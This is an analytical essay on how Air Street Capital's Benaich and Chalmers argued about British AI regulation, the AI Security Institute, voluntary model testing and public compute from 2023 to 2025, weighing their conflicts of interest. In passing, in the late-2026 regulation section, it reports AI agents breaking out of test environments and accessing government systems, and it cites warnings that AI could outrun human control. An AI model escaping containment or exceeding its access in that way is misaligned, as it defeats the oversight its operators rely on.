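# Air Street Press and Guide to AI on British AI policy, 2023 to 2025

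## The authors, their publication and the policies they wrote about

Air Street Press is the publication of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies. Between 2023 and 2025, the firm's founder, Nathan Benaich, and his colleague Alex Chalmers wrote about how Britain should handle AI, both there and in Guide to AI, a monthly newsletter. They supported the government's decision to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines or data, instead of passing one general law. They thought the state changed its plans too often and spent too little on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. They wanted it to support start-ups by buying from them rather than investing in them.

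### The authors and the firm

Benaich came to investing from science, with a Cambridge doctorate in cancer biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *Nathan Benaich* profile. He made his first investments in 2013 and founded Air Street in 2019. He still picks the companies alone, and Air Street Capital lists him as its only member of investment staff. People in the industry call someone in this position a solo GP, short for general partner, the person who runs a fund and decides where its money goes.

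Air Street's second fund, announced in September 2023, was $121 million. Its third, in March 2026, was $232 million and made Air Street the largest venture firm in Europe run by a single general partner, as Tech.eu reported in *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026). The firm invests between $500,000 and $15 million in early-stage companies in Europe and North America, and makes a few later investments of up to $25 million. Air Street Press's announcement of the fund listed its fields as software, developer tools and infrastructure, biology and science, and defence and security. The companies Benaich has backed, some of them before Air Street existed, include Synthesia (AI video), Wayve (self-driving cars), Delian Alliance Industries (autonomous defence systems), and Lambda and Crusoe (computing infrastructure for AI).

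Chalmers joined Air Street in August 2023 from Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy. Benaich explained in *2023 review* that he had hired Chalmers to run policy and strategic communications for both Air Street and the companies it had invested in. So Chalmers wrote about policy as part of a job that included advancing those companies' interests. He has since left. UnHerd's *Alex Chalmers* page describes him as an editor at the magazine Works in Progress and the author of the newsletter Chalmermagne.

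### The newsletter, the essays and the annual report

Guide to AI was a monthly round-up of policy, research, industry and start-up news, with nearly 25,000 subscribers by January 2024. British policy could be a small part of an issue. In Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter December 2023* (2023), Benaich and Chalmers gave most of their political coverage to the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, the EU's AI Act and Chinese chips. They covered Britain in a short item on a self-driving cars bill and a plug for the firm's own campaign on university companies. Most of the detailed proposals are in the essays, each of which makes a single case at length.

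The State of AI Report is a third product, a free annual survey of the whole field that Benaich has published since 2018. The 2025 edition ran to more than 300 slides. Its *About the State of AI* page calls the survey independent, although its editor invests in the industry it covers. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 edition published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

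Air Street Press launched in early 2024. In its opening post, the firm said it had outgrown its home-made blog and wanted its analysis, community work and "campaigning for policy change" in one place. The 2023 essays now on the site were therefore written before it existed.

The newsletter's change of name can confuse anyone looking for old issues. In July 2025 Benaich's *Guide to AI* archive still listed them as "Your guide to AI". In the issue of 9 November 2025, Air Street Press introduced the newsletter as State of AI, "formerly known as Guide to AI". The firm then relabelled earlier issues, so the December 2023 issue now uses the name State of AI in its welcome to readers, although Benaich did not adopt that name until almost two years later. An item called "State of AI: June 2023" is an issue of the newsletter, not an edition of the annual report.

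If the firm could change old titles, it could presumably have changed old arguments too. But Air Street Press says its 2023 essays on British policy were last modified in early February 2024, and its submission to the government's AI plan in October 2024.

Benaich and Chalmers both signed the newsletter of 10 December 2023, four months after Chalmers arrived. Both also signed the issue of 2 February 2025, although Air Street gives Chalmers's time at the firm as 2023 to 2024. Benaich signed alone from 2 March 2025. The policy essays mostly use "we" and are best read as the firm's view, while Benaich's notes from his public appearances use "I".

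### What the authors stood to gain

A venture fund makes money when the young companies it part-owns become valuable. Nearly everything Air Street asked of the government would help with that. Light regulation keeps down a start-up's legal costs, cheap public compute spares it a large bill, and easier public contracts bring it revenue. State support for small funds helps fund managers like Benaich.

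The authors acknowledged some of this. In *Staying the course*, a late-summer 2023 essay defending Britain's approach to regulation, Air Street Press said that a firm investing in AI would naturally be "sceptical of the most pessimistic narratives" about its dangers. "This perspective shapes the argument that follows," the authors added. The warning is fair, but it covers only their view of safety, and they gave no similar warning about compute or public contracts.

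The overlap is closest in Air Street Press' August 2024 submission, *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*. Air Street asked for public computers to be open to companies that had not yet reached a Series B, usually the second large round of fundraising. Most of the start-ups it funds are in this group. It also wanted the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, to start backing solo GPs, who run investment funds alone. It suggested that an outside company such as CoreWeave or Crusoe might run the public cluster better than the government could. The submission does not mention that Benaich had listed Crusoe among his own earlier investments in January 2024.

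Air Street also argued in the submission that a manager with a track record of one or two funds should not need state money. It had raised two funds itself by then, so by its own standard it may have been too well established for the help it wanted for others.

Air Street also had personal ties to the government. Ian Hogarth, who had co-written the State of AI Report with Benaich, left to chair the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit set up in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. Benaich disclosed this in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023* (2023). *Staying the course* doesn't mention it, though it lists the Taskforce's £100 million budget among the strengths of the British approach. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a fellow at Air Street in 2022, became the science department's first frontier AI researcher and advised on safety and compute before the Taskforce existed.

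In September 2025 Benaich announced in *Guide to AI* that Air Street was partnering with the chipmaker Nvidia on a £2 billion investment in British AI. This tie came too late to explain the essays of 2023 and 2024, but it is relevant to anything the firm has written about British compute since.

Air Street can be right about procurement or supercomputers even though it is an investor, but its factual claims need support from another source when they favour its own portfolio.

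### The policies, 2023 to 2025

People in the field usually count compute in GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers designed these chips to draw images, but the chips also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months, and running it requires further computation for every answer to a user.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. For its 2023 summit, the British government used the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a definition quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023). The models that qualify change as the technology advances, so OpenAI's GPT-4, which led the field at the time of the summit, is no longer considered one.

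The main events ran as follows.

- March 2023: the Conservative government publishes a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which Seger (2024) includes among the policy highlights in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*. It leaves AI to existing regulators, an arrangement known as sector-led regulation.
- Later in 2023: the government commits an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renames the Frontier AI Taskforce.
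- 1 and 2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight governments, China's among them, sign a joint declaration, and eight AI labs agree to give several governments early access to their models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute. In the same week, as Connected by Data recorded in *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the government says that new computers in Bristol and Cambridge will form its AI Research Resource.
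- July 2024: Labour takes office. On 26 July the science secretary, Peter Kyle, tells UK Parliament (2024) that he has appointed the tech entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI, and sets out next steps on regulating frontier systems.
- August 2024: the new government drops compute spending that its predecessor had promised, including a supercomputer for Edinburgh.
- 13 January 2025: the government publishes Clifford's plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, with 50 recommendations. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorses it.

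A law on the most advanced AI systems was a real possibility under both the Conservative and Labour governments. In *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*, Heywood (2025) recalls widespread rumours late in the Conservatives' time in office that they would legislate on frontier models after all. Air Street was therefore defending an approach that ministers themselves might have abandoned.

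### How the writing reached government

Benaich had worked out most of his case before Chalmers joined. In June 2023 he sat on a panel at London Tech Week with Benedict Macon-Cooney, chief policy strategist at the Tony Blair Institute, and Darren Jones, a Labour MP who chaired the Commons business committee. The institute, a think tank, was presenting a report on AI. In notes he later published on Air Street Press, Benaich approved of Britain's approach to regulation, called its compute plans too small and too slow, and complained that a few incumbents had captured public procurement. Jones heard at least some of this, but the notes also include points the panel didn't reach.

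His next hearing, a more formal one, was on 19 September 2023, when he gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The other witnesses were from IBM, BT and a journalism start-up. He introduces himself as a venture capital investor in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He told the peers that generative AI companies had raised about $6 billion in San Francisco over roughly four years, compared with about $365 million in London. He said Britain could not lead in science and technology through "piecemeal amounts of money".

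The notes on Air Street Press include a defence of sector-led regulation and an estimate that British researchers had fewer than 1,000 GPUs between them, but Benaich raised neither in the session. He did say there that some of the material had not fitted into the time. Still, it would be a mistake to quote the notes as evidence given to the committee.

When the committee reported in February 2024, Benaich added a line to his post saying that it had called on the government to reject "the safety panic" and regulatory capture, where companies bend the rules in their own favour. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) confirms that the peers found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and warned of regulatory capture. They also wanted the government to tackle near-term security and societal risks, which Benaich left out.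 The peers agreed with Benaich on the first two points, but he was one of several witnesses, and they may not have got their view from him.

The last route was through Downing Street, where Chalmers attended a roundtable after Kyle commissioned the AI plan. In August 2024 the firm followed up with its written submission, addressed to Clifford. Other interested parties could also write in. Air Street had therefore put its views to someone whose recommendations the government later adopted, but a resemblance between his plan and the submission would not be enough to show that the submission influenced the plan.

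Air Street claims to have influenced policy on spinouts, companies formed around university research in which the university usually takes a share. Benaich had campaigned since 2021 for universities to take less. After an independent review reported in November 2023, he wrote that the government had accepted "a number of key Air Street reforms". In August 2024, the firm told Clifford that the same review had been too generous to universities and had taken its recommended shares from TenU, which Air Street calls the lobbying arm of the universities' technology transfer offices. Both accounts may be accurate, since the review also dealt with slow negotiations and secrecy over terms. But universities seem to have got more of what they wanted on the size of their share than Air Street did.

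Three disputes recur throughout this writing. The first is whether existing regulators, together with a government testing body and voluntary agreements with AI companies, can deal with advanced AI, or whether Britain needs a law. The second is whether public spending on compute was too small and too erratic, or whether ministers were right to doubt that a large supercomputer was worth the money. The third is whether the state does more for start-ups and the taxpayer by buying start-ups' products or by investing in the companies.

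## Regulation, the Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

On 17 August 2023, eleven weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park, Air Street Press published *Staying the course*, its main defence of sector-led regulation. Prominent researchers had been warning that AI could cause human extinction, and ministers had begun to sound embarrassed by their policy. The AI minister had written to The Economist to object to the term "light-touch", which the magazine had taken from the government. Air Street feared that press coverage and lobbying would push Britain to change course.

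### The case for existing regulators

Air Street Press argued that regulators should not try to eliminate risk, because restricting a useful product has drawbacks. People use many dangerous things every day with little or no regulation, and society accepts this because the things are useful and few people misuse them.

On this view, AI is a general purpose technology with uses in almost every part of the economy, so its risks depend on how people use it. A language model can cause serious harm by misreading a patient's notes, but not much by misreading a restaurant menu. The people best placed to judge the risk are therefore those who know the setting, and many of them already work for regulators. Air Street's examples included the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which sets standards for medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection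 law and had already investigated facial recognition.

Britain had handled the personal computer this way, the firm argued. It extended existing consumer standards and passed narrow laws, such as the Computer Misuse Act, when specific problems arose, rather than setting up a "Government Office for the PC" or passing a general law on computing. The comparison works well for most uses of AI but less well for the most advanced models, because it depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. Parliament could wait for hacking to become a problem before legislating against it, but anyone who thinks the first serious failure of an advanced AI system might be catastrophic has no reason to accept waiting for one.

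The argument also applies much better to the use of AI than to its development. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, recounts that the government chose to govern AI at the point of use and left the building of frontier models unregulated. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were appearing earlier, while developers were still building their systems. A medicines regulator, for example, can't do much about problems a model causes inside the laboratory that is training it.

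Outside opinion on the white paper was mixed. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a journal article, suggested that a sector-led approach could produce rules suited to each context, which is close to Air Street's view. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, was more critical. Its report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), published a month before Air Street's essay, made 18 recommendations for strengthening the framework. The institute thought existing regulators left parts of the economy uncovered, and it wanted legal duties where the white paper relied on guidance.

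Air Street responded to concerns about regulatory gaps by arguing that regulation has always grown to deal with problems nobody predicted. It added that a new AI regulator might lack money or a clear remit, just as the government's team for monitoring new risks might. This is a reasonable reply about money, but it doesn't address powers. Parliament could let a new regulator demand information from a company, which a monitoring team without such powers could only request.

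Air Street conceded that existing regulators would need more resources. Without in-house experts, they would depend on companies and campaigners with their own agendas. The firm wanted the civil service to pay technical staff more, as the state research agency ARIA could already do.

It also conceded that the white paper was too optimistic about liability, the question of who pays when an AI system causes harm. In his notes for a Lords hearing that September, published by Air Street Press as *AI and the Future of Britain*, Benaich proposed that developers should answer for their data and for testing a model before release, but not for everything a customer later did with it. Air Street had expected liability to become a practical problem sooner than the government did. More than three years later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted it among the gaps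 in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### The comparison with the EU

Air Street used the EU's AI Act to show what could go wrong with a general law. Officials had prepared the original text in 2019 and 2020, before the surge of interest in foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Legislators added rules for these models late. Air Street Press thought the additions "slapdash" and expected many developers to face two overlapping sets of duties. Because the EU had been slow to finish the law, it could still respond to this breakthrough, but it might not be able to do so with the next.

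The firm also doubted that European governments could enforce the Act. The European Parliament's draft required each country to designate one market surveillance authority, which Air Street believed would force countries to create dedicated AI regulators. Health regulators would then lose the job of applying the rules to health, and the new bodies would have to poach their staff. This was a fair concern about that draft because no single body knows every sector, although a country could in principle have given the task to an existing one.

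Air Street's broadest complaint was that heavy rules protect large companies. Small developers may be unable to afford the legal teams that large companies can easily pay for, and the Act risked placing the same burden on some providers of open-source models as on Big Tech. The firm thought GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had already entrenched the companies it was aimed at. It saw a similar danger in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders had set entry conditions that small firms could not meet.

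This argument is strong against duties that fall on everyone, but much weaker against a law that applies only to the few companies building the most powerful models, which is the kind of law British ministers later considered.

### Extreme risk and open models

Benaich had set out his doubts about extreme risk in June 2023, in his notes for the London Tech Week panel. Air Street Press published them as *AI and the Future of Britain*, the same title as the Lords notes. He wrote that large technology companies and a "vocal minority" worried about extinction had taken over the debate. He argued that nobody had shown how existing systems could lead to a "God-like AI" bent on destroying the world, and that people who could not describe a risk should not expect a policy to prevent it. Ian Hogarth, who was soon to chair the Taskforce, had used the phrase "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay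 that April.

Two months later Air Street praised the Taskforce's £100 million budget. This was consistent with Benaich's complaint that nobody had described the danger properly, because a government team that studies advanced models might find out whether the danger exists, and it imposes no compliance costs on start-ups. Air Street Press also noted that the State of AI Report had drawn attention to the big labs' small safety teams two years before. The firm accepted that regulation might have to tighten as AI improved, but it never said what evidence would justify tighter rules.

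The Tony Blair Institute wanted the state to go further. The report it presented at the June panel proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would study and test advanced AI and become the "brain" of a future regulator. Benaich recommended the report, though he did not discuss the laboratory in his notes. The Taskforce and its successor took on much of this research and testing, but they had no regulator to act on the results, so a developer could hear about a problem and release the model anyway.

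By November 2026 the successor body's directors were describing a possible route to the kind of danger Benaich had doubted. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models. The prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and said they were "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control.

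The letter falls short of the demonstration Benaich asked for, but it came from the body that grew out of the Taskforce. Air Street had defended a flexible approach because Britain could respond to new evidence, so by the firm's own reasoning the letter is a good reason to reconsider whether the rules are strong enough.

Benaich's firmest objection was to licensing, which would require developers to get official permission for a model. He suspected that big companies supported licensing because it would hamper open-source rivals, whose models anyone can download, run or alter. Air Street's companies also stood to gain from avoiding licences, but the suspicion was not limited to investors. The Lords committee also warned of regulatory capture in its February 2024 report.

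In his Lords notes, Benaich added that no frontier model likely to be openly released soon would be powerful enough to pose a serious safety risk. He was talking about the models of 2023, and his reassurance is now out of date. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If testers find a worrying ability in a closed model, people may be able to download an open model with a similar ability within about half a year, and no one can recall the copies.

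But those two models are Chinese, which is a problem for supporters of licensing too. A British licence could restrict companies that operate in Britain but could not stop a developer in China from publishing a model.

### China's invitation to Bletchley

Air Street opposed inviting China to the 2023 summit. In Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, the firm argued that democracies, which had not yet agreed among themselves on many of the issues, had little to gain from including a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions. The firm saw the calls to include China as evidence that plans for global AI governance were not serious.

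Darren Jones, the Labour MP who had shared the June panel with Benaich, disagreed. He wrote that China "ought to be" there (UKTN, 2023), but accepted that tension with the United States would keep military AI off the agenda.

Two days before the summit, the foreign policy institute Chatham House made the fuller case for including China in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). It argued that China was a leading developer of AI and had already written detailed rules for it, so an agreement without China would leave out much of the problem. It also took the threat seriously, noting that the British government called China an "epoch-defining" challenge and had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network, and it recommended caution and a long view.

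*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported that China attended the summit and signed its declaration on the risks of AI. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage with the US commerce secretary. Wu said in his speech that all nations had a right to develop AI, an apparent reference to American limits on chip exports. He also defended the open release of models, a position Benaich shared.

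None of this subverted the summit or did much to show that the invitation had changed Chinese policy, since the declaration committed its signatories to cooperation only in general terms. Henshall interviewed experts who disagreed about what might follow. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security said China tended to put its rivalry with America ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations.

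China later set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it existed mainly to represent China in international discussions and did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself. Other countries now have a Chinese body to talk to, as Chatham House might have hoped, but Air Street could fairly ask what the talks have achieved. Britain will face the same question in 2027, when it hosts the G20, which includes China, and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

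### Early access without a law

*Staying the course* ended with the government's best news, that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had persuaded three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to give it early access to their strongest models. Air Street Press wrote that he had done this "without having to pass a single sentence of legislation".

At that stage he had only a promise, and the first pre-release test that Air Street knew of came almost a year later, when Anthropic submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the AI Safety Institute. Air Street Press reported this in its July 2024 newsletter and noted that nobody had published any details of the testing.

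The same issue came out just after Labour's election victory, and the authors were unsure the Institute would prosper. It owed its existence to Sunak's "personal patronage", they wrote, and Keir Starmer did not share his interest in AI. They also expected Labour to pass a limited law on the most powerful models.

The Institute did better than they feared. Starmer's government kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it has since survived another change of prime minister. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg now describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the government had added £500 million in its 2026 Budget for a group of projects that includes frontier testing and cyber defence.

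Voluntary access also produced useful work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Safety bodies in several other countries use its testing software.

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that voluntary testing depends on the companies' continued willingness to take part. The arrangement did fail in September 2026, although the pressure came from the White House, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had by then withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*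 that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

The White House changed its mind in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but the British government had no legal means of ending it.

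A British law might not have ended it either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a reason to cooperate. But it could not overrule the American government, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might launch later in Britain or not at all. Sunak's method was quicker than legislation and got real results, but Air Street overstated its value, because voluntary agreements can be easy to suspend.

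Labour has not passed the law that Air Street expected. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, require incident reports and stop dangerous systems. AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The MPs also rejected the idea that regulation must hold back growth. They argued that businesses and the public would not adopt AI widely if they did not trust it, and that the incidents had already damaged that trust.

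Later that month the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent checks on developers, but he still asked companies to cooperate. The AI Security Institute says it does not seek to impose requirements. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law on frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass" and that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds was more worried about what Britain might lose by passing a law, whereas Air Street had defended the absence of one as a sign of Britain's good judgement.

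## Public computing power and the Edinburgh supercomputer

Benaich approved of the Conservatives' approach to regulation but thought their compute plans were too small and too slow. In his June 2023 panel notes on Air Street Press, he wrote that ministers planned to spend £900 million and had a target of 3,000 GPUs, when some corporate labs already had ten times as many. Anthropic, by comparison, had suggested that the United States spend $4 billion over three years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

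### The cost of a chip

Benaich didn't work out the cost per chip, but it makes the British plan look like very poor value. Spending £900 million on 3,000 GPUs comes to £300,000 each, while Anthropic's figures come to $40,000 each, or about £32,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The comparison is very rough, though, because ministers meant the £900 million to pay for an exascale supercomputer as well as the GPUs for AI researchers. Anthropic's figure was also only a proposal for a huge order, and the two budgets may have covered different shares of the buildings, staff and electricity.

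Isambard-AI, which Britain has since built in Bristol, gives a better idea of the price. Olson (2026) reported in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that it cost £225 million and has about 5,500 Nvidia chips. That is roughly £41,000 a chip, or $55,000 at Olson's exchange rate, which is more than Anthropic proposed but far less than £300,000. Isambard-AI also took Britain well past 3,000 GPUs for a quarter of the £900 million, so Benaich was right that the target was low.

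The gap with the companies has still widened. Anthropic now has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a single data centre in Tennessee, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. In his Lords notes, also on Air Street Press, Benaich wrote that only a few companies would create the most powerful models and that government could probably make a difference only "around the margins". If so, company clusters were a poor yardstick for public spending, because no budget that a British chancellor might approve would have matched them. A better test is whether researchers and small companies could get enough compute for their own work, and in 2023 many could not. DSIT, the science department, later described public systems as routinely oversubscribed in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025).

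Benaich also criticised the aim of reaching exascale by 2026, because exascale was "online in the private sector already". An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. Whether he was right depends on how precise those calculations must be. The main ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, measures speed using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Most AI work needs far fewer digits, so AI chips can use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and run much faster.

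Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip in 2023, could do up to 312 trillion calculations a second at 16 bits but 19.5 trillion at 64 bits. A company with 30,000 of them, ten times the British target, would have had more than nine exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second) at 16 bits and about 0.6 at 64 bits. The only computer then ranked as exascale was Frontier, which belonged to the US government. Companies often leave their machines out of the ranking, so a private exascale machine may have existed. But Benaich was probably comparing low-precision AI clusters with a 64-bit target. His claim lacks support when both are measured at the same precision.

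### The August 2024 cuts

In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing. According to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*, £800 million of this was for an exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the group of public AI computers that includes Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. The government kept a further £300 million in AIRR funding, which it had already distributed. Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for its supercomputer and had expected to start installing the machine in 2025.

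In September, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, added a note to its website describing the exascale project as "paused, not cancelled". UKRI was still working on a long-term plan with the science department, so "paused" had some basis. But the university had an empty building, and the project had no money or start date.

Air Street told Clifford in its submission that the decision was "short-sighted and wrong" and asked for its reversal. In the September newsletter on Air Street Press, the authors reported that ministers, facing criticism, had begun to claim that the Edinburgh machine would have been unsuitable for AI and that the Conservatives had never funded their promises. The authors called both claims "highly misleading" and said they had explained this elsewhere. The explanation isn't in the submission, which moves from condemning the decision directly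 to proposing rules for using a public cluster.

### Whether the money existed

The science department said the Conservatives had allocated no new funding for either programme in their spending plans. Andrew Griffith, a science minister in the outgoing government, replied that his government had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion a year and promised another 10% in its manifesto. He added that officials had expected the department to underspend its budget that year.

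None of this shows that the money for Edinburgh had been budgeted. A record total can leave out a particular project, a manifesto promise lapses when the party loses, and one year's underspend would not pay for a machine with costs spread over several years. UKRI says in its statement on large computers that projects "will only proceed once funding has been identified". John Womersley, a former research council head who was advising Edinburgh, told Times Higher Education that people there "knew this wasn't nailed down", though they thought it would probably go ahead. The AIRR's £500 million looks a little firmer, since the Conservatives had pledged it in the 2023 Autumn Statement, as Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* noted.

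"Unfunded" seems to have been accurate, but it wrongly implied that ministers had no choice. The government's settled budgets ran only to the spring of 2025, so most new projects lasting several years would have lacked money beyond that date. Ministers could have promised to find it in the next spending review, and ten months later they did. Air Street had good reason to complain about the excuse, but "highly misleading" is too strong.

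The firm had already warned in a 2023 essay on Air Street Press that larger sums were unlikely while the government's borrowing rules treated investment like day-to-day spending.

### Whether the machine suited AI

A supercomputer simulating the weather or the air flowing over a wing repeats its calculations a vast number of times, and each step starts from the result of the last. Small rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless, so much of this work needs 64-bit numbers. A neural network tolerates rounding much better because its output depends on the combined effect of many approximate values.

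Isambard-AI's headline figure depends heavily on how its performance is counted. It scores a little over 0.2 exaFLOPS on the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 ranking, but its makers give a figure of about 21 exaFLOPS for AI, roughly a hundred times as high. The gap is partly because the 64-bit score is measured, while the AI figure is a theoretical maximum. DSIT reports the larger kind of figure in "AI exaFLOPS", so anyone comparing two supercomputers needs to check which kind is given for each.

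An exascale machine at Edinburgh would have been about five times as fast as Isambard-AI at 64-bit precision. With similar chips, it would also have provided roughly 100 AI exaFLOPS. The final design was not settled, but EPCC (2024), the university's supercomputing centre, was preparing for a large GPU-based system, which would almost certainly have been suitable for AI.

Ministers could have made the more careful argument that circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up space on a chip, so a government that mainly wants AI capacity can get more for its money from chips with fewer of them. This is a sensible reason to build AI computers as well, but it doesn't remove the need for simulation. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, argued that AI was helping simulations run faster and more accurately but rarely replaced them entirely. He had a project to defend, and he also claimed that the largest simulations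 were much bigger than the calculations needed to train current AI models, which is doubtful for frontier models. His main point is more convincing, and the government has since accepted it by paying for a machine that will run both simulations and AI.

Womersley made a better argument for caution. He said that for every problem that needs a machine of Edinburgh's size, ten need a machine a tenth as powerful and a hundred need one a hundredth as powerful. A country that spends too much on its largest computer can leave most of its scientists short of computing power. Womersley worked for the university that had just lost the computer, so he had little to gain from saying this. Air Street called for the Edinburgh funding to be restored without considering whether several smaller machines would have been more useful.

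### The money returns

Clifford's Action Plan of January 2025 set a target of expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's policy page *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). In June the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restored up to £750 million for Edinburgh, according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025). The Compute Roadmap followed in July with more than £1 billion for the AIRR, so Labour had promised more money than it had withdrawn.

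The Roadmap defined the twentyfold target as an increase from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 in 2030. Meeting it would take fewer than twenty times as many chips, because newer chips perform more calculations per second. DSIT's explanation of the unit doesn't specify a numerical precision, so the government could reach part of the target by counting calculations done at lower precision.

Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reported that the government had announced a £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR, separate from Edinburgh's and not due to start until 2030, the target's final year. A £36 million upgrade to Dawn, called Zenith, opened in June 2026 with about six times Dawn's performance.

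DSIT expects private companies to build most of the country's compute, as Benaich did. The Roadmap forecasts that Britain will need at least six gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the data centre capacity it had in 2025. To attract these data centres, the government is setting up AI Growth Zones, where it helps developers find land and power. The government's own machines are mainly for work the market would not pay for.

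### Who gets to use the machines

In its submission on Air Street Press, Air Street asked for compute applications from academics and pre-Series B start-ups to be as short as possible, because many users need compute in bursts. Before paying for a large training run, for example, a team might want to check that its model improves predictably as it grows, and a form that takes months to process is no use for that. In the 2023 essay, the firm had recommended following the San Francisco Compute Group, which used a single form. The firm also accepted that some capacity would go to projects that failed.

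The firm wanted the government to rely on outside measures of quality, such as a team's publications and submissions to major conferences, instead of running its own assessments. It also suggested a private operator, perhaps Crusoe, one of Benaich's investments.

Short application forms make sense for small allocations, where a failed project wastes little. Judging applicants by their publication records is a worse idea, because it favours established academics and many good start-ups don't publish. Air Street warned against subsidising incumbents, but free compute for young companies is also a subsidy.

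The Roadmap resembles these proposals in several ways. It opened the AIRR to start-ups and other companies, promised quicker applications for short projects, and planned to buy cloud computing for bursts of demand. It also raised the possibility of private operators. But DSIT kept control of who gets computing time. It said it would favour national priorities and large, ambitious projects, and it reserved capacity for the AI Security Institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

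Olson found that a committee within UKRI, the government's research funding agency, decides who can use Isambard-AI by ranking applications on quality and checking them against the government's priorities. About a quarter of the machine's time goes to companies, most of them small or medium-sized, including the kind Air Street focuses on. One is Cosine, which is training a language model for banks and other heavily regulated businesses. Another, Prima Mente, is building models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, according to Hazell.

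### The machines in late 2026

*The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarised a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultants London Economics, which called the speed of the AIRR's set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities had used the AIRR for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said it had led to new products, services or other innovations. Capacity was sufficient during the period the consultants studied, but they saw signs that demand was approaching the limit. Isambard-AI now runs at more than 90% of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available.

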